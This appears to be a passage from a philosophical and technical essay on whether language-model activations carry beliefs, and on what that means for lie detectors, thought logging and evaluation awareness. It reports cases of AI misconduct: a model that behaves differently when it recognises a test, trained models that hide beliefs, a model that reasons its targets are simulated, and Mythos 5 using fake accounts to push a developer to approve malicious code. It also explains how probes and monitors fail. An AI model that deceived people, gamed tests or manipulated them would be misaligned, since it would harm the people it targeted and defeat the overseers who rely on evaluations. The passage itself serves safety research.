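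| Make the text and the world disagree | Some internal state follows the world | Behaviour follows the cues that paid off in training | Different labels may suit different tasks | Partly |
| Remove notes, labels or earlier text | Much of the skill survives | The skill collapses | Either result | No clear example |

Deflationism is mainly a view about what the results mean, so it rules out very few findings. It does require some labels to predict better than others.

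### Correcting a mistaken state

Harding's test for misrepresentation is to correct a model's internal state and check whether the output improves, and the model's own mistakes are a natural place to try it. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) traced mistakes in artificial school maths problems, using probes on the activations to identify which quantities the model treated as necessary for the answer and which as ready to calculate. In most wrong solutions, the first error involved a quantity that, according to the probes, the model had wrongly treated as necessary or ready. Probes could detect some of the mistakes before the model had written its first step. These findings fit the representationalist's prediction, but they are correlational, and correcting the states would be a stronger test.

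*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes one such correction. A model had to work out −(5 + (4 × 9)), which is −41. It treated the minus sign as a subtraction from −1 and answered −42. When the researchers strengthened an internal feature associated with multiplication just before the mistake, the model multiplied by −1 and got the right answer. This is a single case, and the boost might make the model multiply whether or not it should. Researchers could test this by applying the same boost to problems that call for subtraction.

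More generally, edits may not show how a network normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many intervention methods often produce activations unlike those the network produces on its own. A corrected answer that depends on such activations may show only what researchers can force the network to do.

### Predicting answers to unfamiliar questions

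By Geiger and colleagues' standard, a good claim about representation helps predict what a model will do with new inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They used familiar prompts to locate variables inside a model, then used those variables to predict whether the model would answer unfamiliar prompts correctly.

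They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on five kinds of task. One was the task about Juana and Kristi, where the key variable is a position, first or second, that identifies one of two names. For each new prompt, the researchers ran the model and noted which position its answer implied. They then copied the activations for this variable into runs on familiar prompts that the model had answered correctly. If the answers in those runs now imply the same position, the model probably reached its new answer by its usual method, so that answer is probably right. Otherwise, the model reached it some other way, and it deserves less trust.

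When the researchers used names from another language, the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. They scored each method of telling right answers from wrong ones by the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 50%. With the unfamiliar names, the copying method scored 99.7%, while the model's own confidence scored at most 76.7%, compared with up to 93.5% on familiar names. In a task about prices with an unfamiliar currency format, the copying method scored 85.6% and confidence at most 63.1%. The copying method did best in eight of the ten changed settings.

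Huang and colleagues also found states in early layers that strongly affected the output but hardly helped to predict whether the output would be correct. The model probably computes these states whether or not it gets the answer right. So even if intervening on a state works on familiar prompts, that state may not explain the model's behaviour on unfamiliar ones.

The method requires researchers to know roughly which algorithm the model uses. It had little or no advantage on multiple-choice questions that covered many subjects and shared only a format. It also predicts whether an answer is right without settling what the variable is about, since "second" could be a person's place in a story or a word's place in a sentence. An ecological theorist can add that the names and prices were in the prompt, so the variable may just be how the model picks up information available in the text.

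### Taking the answer out of the prompt

That reply is weaker when the current input leaves out the answer. Othello-GPT does well on such a test, while CodeLlama, which could search its prompt, kept no running record. A control in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* shows that decoding alone is a poor guide here. A decoder reconstructed the situations in simple stories with 98.1% accuracy from the activations of the language model Qwen2.5-7B. The decoder reached 98.5% when it received only the numbers the model assigns to the current sentence's words before any layer has processed them, so it could track the situations without the model's layers.

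A researcher could also remove a support that the model normally has. For example, the model could read a long description, write nothing down, and lose access to the earlier words before the question arrives. If it still answered well, it must have carried the information forward, which would be good evidence of a compact internal record. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a language model keeps much of what it has computed in the activations for earlier words, and blocking access to those words could remove an internal record along with the text. People also fail at long multiplication without paper, and few would conclude from this that they don't represent numbers.

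Some evidence hints that labels in the text matter. *LEAD* (2026) compares the mistakes of OpenAI's o4-mini on two puzzles. In Tower of Hanoi, where each disc has its own number, most of the model's mistakes were bad moves. In Checkers Jumping, which uses rows of identical pieces, most were errors in updating the position after a move. The paper suggests that numbering the pieces or the squares would reduce these errors. If so, the model's ability to keep track of the position would depend partly on how the text labels things, as an ecological theorist would expect. But the puzzles differ in other ways too, so a proper test would add and remove the numbers within one puzzle.

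### Four standards for belief

A record of a board covers very little. To say that a model has beliefs in general, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for an internal mark of truth, a state that tags a sentence as true or false and helps to determine what the model writes. They propose four standards, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

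- **Accuracy.** The tags are mostly right about settled facts that the model should know.
- **Coherence.** The tags fit together. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same tag, and a sentence and its negation should get opposite ones.
- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the tags works across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use.** The model uses the tags as beliefs when it produces text.

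Researchers can test whether a model's representations are coherent without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model can't treat both "even" and "odd" as likely. To test whether a model uses a representation, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking it whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. A researcher then shifts the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that state was probably guiding its advice.

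The evidence so far is mixed. Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier probes fell short on coherence because they did much worse on negated statements. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction for truth could differ even between positive and negated statements about cities, which is weak evidence against uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein know of no comprehensive test of use. One difficulty in testing it is that true beliefs help a deceptive model as much as an honest one, but the two will write different things.

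Coherence and use depend mainly on the model, while uniformity also depends on researchers' tools. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement and expect that better methods could reveal uniformity that simple probes miss. A deflationist will welcome this, because whether a state counts as a belief then depends partly on how useful it is to the people studying it.

On any list of settled facts, the true statements are also the ones that are easy to verify online and that most Westerners believe, so a probe that seems to detect truth may be detecting one of these other properties. Telling them apart requires cases in which the text is wrong.

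### When the text is wrong

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained networks on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. The measure of preference was

share = *P*(correct) / [*P*(correct) + Σ *P*(false)],

where the sum covers every wrong solution that the error-making program could have produced. A network that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. With random errors, a network of 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, though smaller ones showed no preference for the truth. When one false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem, the same network scored 48.8%, or 49.3% when all the solutions had the same length. A different false rule, which spoiled only the first multiplication, did slightly worse against the truth, so consistency isn't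 the only thing that matters. But a network can learn a consistent error about as well as it learns the truth.

Krestnikov measured only outputs, and a network that gives a false answer may still carry the true one internally. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it mentioned Bob. For Bob, a sum counted as right only if its first digit was one too high, so 23 + 45 made 78. Probes trained on the models' internal activations for Alice's prompts usually still identified the correct answers in Bob's, especially in the middle layers. In later layers, some followed Bob's errors instead. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in performance between the untruthful and truthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used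 to train the probe.

Keeping the correct answers was useful to these models because they still had to produce them for Alice. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) suggests that keeping track of truth can also help a little with predicting ordinary text. In a collection of news articles, annotators had marked about 2.1% of event mentions as certainly false. If one mention in an article was false, the chance that another was false roughly doubled.

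When a model answers falsely but a probe on its activations gives the correct answer, the probe's reading isn't always evidence of firm knowledge. In an example from *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023), a model answers that Sting is a police officer, while a probe classifies that claim as false. Across several models and datasets, such disagreements mostly occurred when the probe or the model's answer was uncertain.

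### A recorder who gets one square wrong

None of these studies combines a consistent error with edits to a well-understood internal record. The following hypothetical experiment illustrates how one could.

Suppose a club keeps transcripts of many real Othello games. Its recorder writes down every move correctly and sometimes notes the colour of the disc on a square. These notes are correct except for square B2, where the recorder always writes the wrong colour. A researcher trains two networks to predict the next move in these games. When a prompt asks for the colour of a square, one network (the "record network") has to predict the recorder's note, while the other (the "outcome network") has to give the colour on the real board.

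| Position | Record network | Outcome network |
|---|---|---|
| Models learn about the world through text | The real board, with B2 reversed when the network predicts a note | The real board |
| A text predictor represents only text | The recorded board, with B2 reversed when the network predicts a move | The real board |
| Ecological theory | No standing board: the network works out a colour from the moves when it needs one | The same |
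| Deflationism | Whichever board best predicts the answers, perhaps a different one for each task | Probably the real board |

A probe for B2 can't distinguish the real colour of the disc from the recorded one, because the recorder always notes the opposite colour and the note therefore carries the same information. Let *v* be +1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white. The note is then −*v*, so a researcher can turn any linear probe for the real colour into an equally accurate probe for the note by reversing its sign. The network's later layers can reverse a sign just as easily.

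The researcher therefore has to find out how the network uses the state. If reversing the state for B2 changes both the predicted moves and the predicted note, the network uses one record for both. If it changes only one of them, the network has separate records and contains some information about each board.

A new task could show which board the record network relies on more generally. A researcher could fine-tune it to say which colour has more discs, using only positions in which B2 is empty, and then test it on positions such as one with 19 white discs and 20 black ones, including one on B2. The recorded board has that disc as white, so white leads by 20 to 19. If the network usually answers "black", it is counting the real board, and if it usually answers "white", it is counting the recorded one. If it ignores B2, each colour has 19 discs and its answers should show no consistent preference.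 In that case, there might be no fact about which colour the state represents.

Both networks would probably track the real board. The moves come from real games, so the real colour of B2 affects which moves are legal, and the models that learned Bob's errors mostly kept the correct answers in their middle layers. The result might be different if the recorder wrote "black" for B2 every time and no later move depended on that disc. Tracking the disc's real colour would then not improve the record network's predictions. That version is closer to the Warsaw example, in which people go on writing the same word after the facts have changed.

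Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy standard would count against a record network that relied on the recorder, even though its training gave it no better source. They allow that, for models trained on artificial data, it may be better to ask whether a belief is reasonable given the evidence.

### What no experiment can settle

A clear result about B2 would settle several disagreements. It could show whether the network keeps a record or works out a colour only when a question arises. If the record network counted discs by their real colours, that would weaken the view that text predictors represent only text. If it counted them by the recorder's colours, that would weaken the view that predicting text is enough to make a model represent the world behind it.

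Theorists can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the record network has made an error. Suppose the network tracks the real disc on B2 and reverses the colour only when it predicts a note. Its answer, "white", is false of the board but correct as a prediction of the note. Suppose instead that it has only the recorder's colour. Harding points out that theorists disagree about such cases, because some deny that a state misrepresents anything when the system works normally and its environment misleads it.

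Someone who raises the hard problem of content, as Hutto and Myin do, can likewise accept every causal finding in the first table, so more edits won't answer the objection. A representationalist needs to argue that a state is false when it fails to match the disc, and that this requires only that matching the disc is the state's job and that the network's success depends on the match. The argument can't assume content at any step. It must also either single out one description of the target, such as "B2 is black", or explain why a state can be true without one. The counting task might help with choosing a description, but it can't show that having a job makes a state capable of being true or false.

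Enactivists still have to explain what social practice adds to training. They might say that people learn through it to notice and correct their own errors, and researchers can test whether models do the same. But if their claim is that only participants in a social practice count as making errors at all, no finding from inside a network could support or refute it.

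## What depends on the answer for alignment

An engineer who wants to stop a language model from doing something harmful can often ignore the dispute about whether its internal states have content. Steering adds a direction to a model's activations while it runs, and editing changes an internal record or the weights behind it. Both require an internal state that reliably affects behaviour, but that state doesn't have to be true or false. Adding the "mine" direction to Othello-GPT's activations changes its predicted moves even if Hutto and Myin are right that the direction has no content.

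A probe can serve as an alarm even if the state it reads doesn't affect the model's behaviour. If the probe's readings tend to rise when the model misbehaves, a developer can use them to choose which sessions to inspect.

Lie detection is more demanding because a lie, on a common definition, is a false statement by someone who believes it to be false. A lie detector therefore has to find a state in the model that is about the same thing as the statement and contradicts it. If the model's activations reflect only which words occur together, or have no content at all, there is no such state to find.

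In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, describe a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope is that detectors will be one auditing tool among many. For that purpose, they can respond to anything that goes along with lying. The strong hope is that they will support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with at least 95% probability", which could be used to argue that a model is safe. Unlike the weak hope, this requires the model's internal states to have representational content.

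### Two early methods

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested two ways of reading a model's beliefs. One, from Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, was to train a probe on statements labelled as true or false. Probes of this kind did much worse on negated statements. A probe can separate "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Japan" by detecting whether the two names belong together, but it will then also label "Paris is not in France" as true.

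Collin Burns and colleagues had avoided labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. If *p*⁺ is the probe's output for a statement and *p*⁻ its output for the negation, training minimises

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term of the loss is zero when the two outputs add up to one, and the second penalises a probe that answers 0.5 to everything. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. On Levinstein and Herrmann's statements, the probes this method produced had a low loss but were poor at telling true from false.

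Their conceptual objection explains how this can happen. Properties other than truth can also belong to exactly one of a statement and its negation. For example, a probe that outputs 1 for sentences without the word "not" and 0 for sentences with it has zero loss. Burns and colleagues adjusted the activations to rule out that particular solution, but a probe could still track other properties, such as whether most people would agree with a statement. Levinstein and Herrmann left open whether models have beliefs. They thought that keeping track of truth might help a model predict text, and that whether models do so is an empirical question.

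### How well newer detectors generalise

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported much better results with linear probes trained on prompts telling a model to be honest or deceptive. They said the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues later found an error in the published code for setting the threshold, and the corrected figure is 73.2%.

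Even that would help with the weak hope. Suppose 100 of a model's 100,000 answers are lies. The probe would flag about 73 of them, along with about 1,000 honest answers, so roughly one in fifteen flagged answers would be a lie. The flags would be useful for choosing which answers to examine more closely, but too unreliable to establish what the model believes.

These probes were tested on lies that a prompt had requested. A model that learned to lie during training might be different, but it's hard to establish that such a model is lying. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have acquired a conditioned reflex with no belief either way. They examined seven existing families of models trained to hide something and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

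They therefore trained 13 models of their own and checked for the hidden belief in other tasks. One had learned to assume that the user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form, "je suis allée". Across new questions of this kind, models built on the newer of two base models acted on the assumption 78% of the time. This resembles Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, because the same information guides behaviour unrelated to the denial.

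The detectors did badly on these models. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. Three detectors that used activations or answer probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models. The best of them, a probe that used the model's activations as it answered the question "did you lie?", scored 0.85 when the model was prompted rather than trained to hide the user's gender, so the training itself probably made the lie harder to detect. A separate language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief, which gave it an unfair advantage.

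Some results are more favourable to representationalists. Across 31 models, detectors did better on prompted lies when the models were more capable. The scores from the probe modelled on Goldowsky-Dill's also contained some information about the trained lies, ranking a random lie above a random honest answer 75% of the time. The probe's balanced accuracy was only 0.52, which suggests its threshold no longer suited these models.

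A probe can also appear to detect lies by tracking the wording of the prompt. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about one subject, such as geography, transferred perfectly to others, such as history. But all the prompts for lies used the same invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions, so the probe may have learned to recognise the invitation. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) removed a similar shortcut. They collected 8,916 answers from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes they tested failed, particularly when the true and false answers came from the same character, so that recognising the prompt didn't help.

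Their test also raises the question of whether, when a model plays a conspiracy theorist, its activations follow what is true or what the character believes. A detector that follows the character's beliefs may be working properly, but it's no use for finding out what is true.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes similar failures when researchers move detectors from one type of lie to another, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for probes that target particular kinds of deception. Targeted probes are a sensible way to pursue the weak hope. The strong hope is a long way off, because nobody can list in advance every way a model might deceive people.

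### Logging a model's thoughts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers goes beyond detecting lies and proposes to explain AI systems through their propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing that Warsaw is the capital of Poland or wanting a program to pass its tests. His main challenge to researchers is to build a thought logger, which would take a description of what is happening inside a system, perhaps with relevant facts about its surroundings, and list the system's attitudes over time. Reason logging would add the system's reasons for each attitude, and mechanism logging would add the internal mechanisms responsible. Chalmers notes that we can do this for people only piecemeal, mostly from their behaviour.

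Anthropic already uses something like a crude thought logger. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes natural language autoencoders, networks that turn activations into written explanations. Another model then checks whether an explanation mentions, for example, a suspicion that the situation is a test.

If content is only an explanatory gloss, as Egan holds, such logs can still help people predict what a model will do. But they can't record a fact about the model's beliefs that is independent of the people who read them. Suppose one logger writes "believes that Warsaw is the capital" and another writes "expects people to write that Warsaw is the capital". If both entries lead to the same predictions in every case anyone cares about, a deflationist has no further fact to use in choosing between them.

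This matters most when someone relies on the log for reassurance. If the log lists no hostile aims, the model may have none, or the logger may only be using a vocabulary suited to a different purpose. Mechanism logging would be affected least, since Egan accepts that vehicles and their effects are real. Chalmers also concedes something by mentioning the system's surroundings, since this allows that activations alone may not determine what a model thinks.

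### Recognising a test

Developers rely heavily on tests to predict how a model will behave after its release, so it matters whether the model can tell a test from real use. In AISI's pre-release tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, says that in one test Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs.

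A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an AISI comparison of two versions of Claude. When researchers asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

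Anthropic's researchers measured this recognition in Mythos 5 by using probes and natural language autoencoders, and by asking the model afterwards. All three measures could distinguish tests from real use and rose when a scenario was more suspicious, but they agreed only weakly about which transcripts showed recognition. Anthropic suggests they may capture different aspects of recognition or just be noisy.

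To check such measures, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it took a prompt to be a test, and to leave the subject out of its written reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations, but none of their methods did so reliably. On Huang and colleagues' ranking measure, where guessing scores 0.5, the best probe had a median of 0.66 across four sets of prompts. The word directions Anthropic had used to swap "spider" for "ant" scored 0.72, and a network trained to answer questions about activations scored 0.63.

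As a detector, one direction in this study scored 0.48 on ordinary conversations between users and a chatbot, no better than guessing. But steering with it towards "test" raised the share of answers with the symbol from 14.8% to 37.5%, and steering the other way reduced it to 0.9%. Changing an internal state can therefore have a large effect on a model's behaviour even when measuring that state is of little use for detection.

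It's also unclear what the model recognised. The symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to a set of multiple-choice exam questions but in only 5% of answers to a set of harmful requests, though both were tests. When the prompt stated that the model was under evaluation, the rate for harmful requests rose to 94.3%. The model seems to have responded both to questions that look like an exam and to the idea of evaluation. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) found a similar difference between models. Smaller ones relied on the format of a prompt, while larger ones often reasoned about the situation. A probe for "this is a test" could therefore detect different things in different models.

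### Whether the reading changes the decision

On a representational reading, a model that recognises a test has an internal state with the content "this is a test", and that content may be false. On a dispositional reading, "recognises a test" summarises how the model behaves differently when a prompt has certain features.

Behaviour alone can show that there is a problem. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. This was a quick study of one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But if they hold up, a developer shouldn't trust a low cheating rate from tests that Fable 5.2 can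 recognise, whatever is going on inside it.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, argues that the important property is invariance, meaning that a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is in a test. Representationalists and dispositionalists can agree on that aim, and both have reason to make tests more realistic.

Representationalists and their critics may disagree about what to do when a test can't be made realistic. Anthropic's researchers reran 200 audit scenarios on Mythos 5 while suppressing directions in its activations related to tests. If those directions represent "this is a test", the reruns estimate how the model would behave if it represented the situation as real. If the directions are only a way to change the model's behavior, the researchers have created one more unusual condition and still have to show that it resembles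 real use.

Suppressing one of three directions clearly reduced the model's remarks about tests and increased misaligned behaviour. The researchers had derived that direction from descriptions of agents that behave differently when observed, so it may not simply mean "this is a test". The other two had smaller or less consistent effects, and some directions unrelated to tests changed misaligned behaviour by a comparable amount. In the transcripts that changed most, the model often noted a concern in its reasoning but went ahead anyway. Anthropic suggests that awareness of a test may affect whether the model acts on a concern more than whether it notices one. Asking only whether the model knew it was in a test would make this hard to discover.

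The two readings also affect how people explain bad behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) recounts that, during an AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated.

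Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. So even if its reasoning that the situation was a simulation reflected a false belief, correcting that belief would not be enough to fix the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This is good advice whether or not such reasoning reflects what the model believes.

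According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved them or because they were aware of the test. The explanation matters because only improvement from training is a reason to give those models more freedom. To tell which explanation is right, researchers need situations that a model doesn't take for tests or internal measures they can trust, and they currently have too little of either.

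### Goals that depend on the setting

Many arguments about misaligned AI describe a goal that a model acquires in training, hides during tests and pursues after release. If the goal is a stored item, like the address in a delivery robot's memory, a researcher might be able to find it, monitor it and delete it. Clear evidence of the goal in one setting would also be a reason to expect it everywhere the model runs.

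If goals are dispositions of a model in a setting, as goal reductionists suggest, there may be no separate goal inside the model to delete. A new tool or a different prompt could bring out a dangerous goal without any change to the weights, and training that removes the goal in one setting could leave it in another. Safety tests would have to cover many settings, because a good result in one would be weaker evidence about the others. A disposition can still be fairly general, as in the late snapshot of o3, which followed invented facts about its grader across many tasks.

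Lie detectors would also be less useful. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that has misaligned goals but isn't aware enough of them to report them, even if it is honest. If asked, such a model would sincerely deny having those goals, and even a perfect lie detector would not flag the denial.

On the other hand, if the dispositional view is right, a model is less likely to carry out a long plan across many separate sessions without detection. To do so, it would probably have to keep track of what it is trying to do, and Cooney and colleagues suggest that the most dangerous kinds of misalignment may need this awareness. But a loose collection of dispositions can still do serious damage in a single session, as the attack on the developer could have done.

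### Studying more than the model

For AI safety, the enactivist and ecological approach would mean studying a model together with its tools, its users and the institutions that run it. For example, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 has additional classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, far below Mythos 5, and no probe on the shared weights would reveal that difference.

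Safety organisations have reached similar conclusions independently of enactivism. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that a developer's rules, safeguards and working habits often affect the risk as much as the model does. For example, the risk depends on whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs, and on how staff respond to a warning. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees, because serious problems can arise long before a finished model is ready for testing.

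On this approach, a developer might withhold permission to publish code, require a person to approve each payment, or block harmful actions as they happen. These measures work whether a model has false beliefs, bad goals, or neither. They also fit Fenoglio's view that people, not models, take responsibility for an answer.

The weakness of these safeguards is that someone has to foresee what the model might do. A safeguard that worked last month may fail once the model has a new tool or gets better at finding ways around it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the common practice of using one AI system to review another's actions and written reasoning. This practice becomes less effective as models' written reasoning becomes less informative. That is a strong practical reason to look at activations too, and an anti-representationalist can do so without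 accepting that they have representational content.

### Two costly mistakes

A developer who trusts a probe that tracks only text may release a dangerous model. The probe from *Rift* would have looked perfect on every subject the researchers tried, yet it might have missed a model that lied without being invited to play a fiction game. The harm is greatest when developers rely on a clean reading instead of other precautions, such as requiring a person to approve risky actions.

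Dismissing internal structures because their content is unproven can also be a serious mistake. Suppose suppressing a direction makes a model accept forged permissions that it would otherwise reject. The developer has learned that the model's good behaviour depends on something that may be weaker in real use, which is a warning worth heeding even if nobody can say what the direction represents.

The evidence a developer needs should therefore depend on how the finding will be used. A correlation is enough to justify a closer look, and an intervention that changes behaviour is enough to justify adding a safeguard. Relaxing a safeguard because a model "believes" or "wants" the right thing requires much more evidence. The internal state described in those terms should predict behaviour in unfamiliar settings, match the facts when the text contradicts them, and guide the model's actions even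 when it has a reason to hide them. No lie detector tested so far meets that standard.
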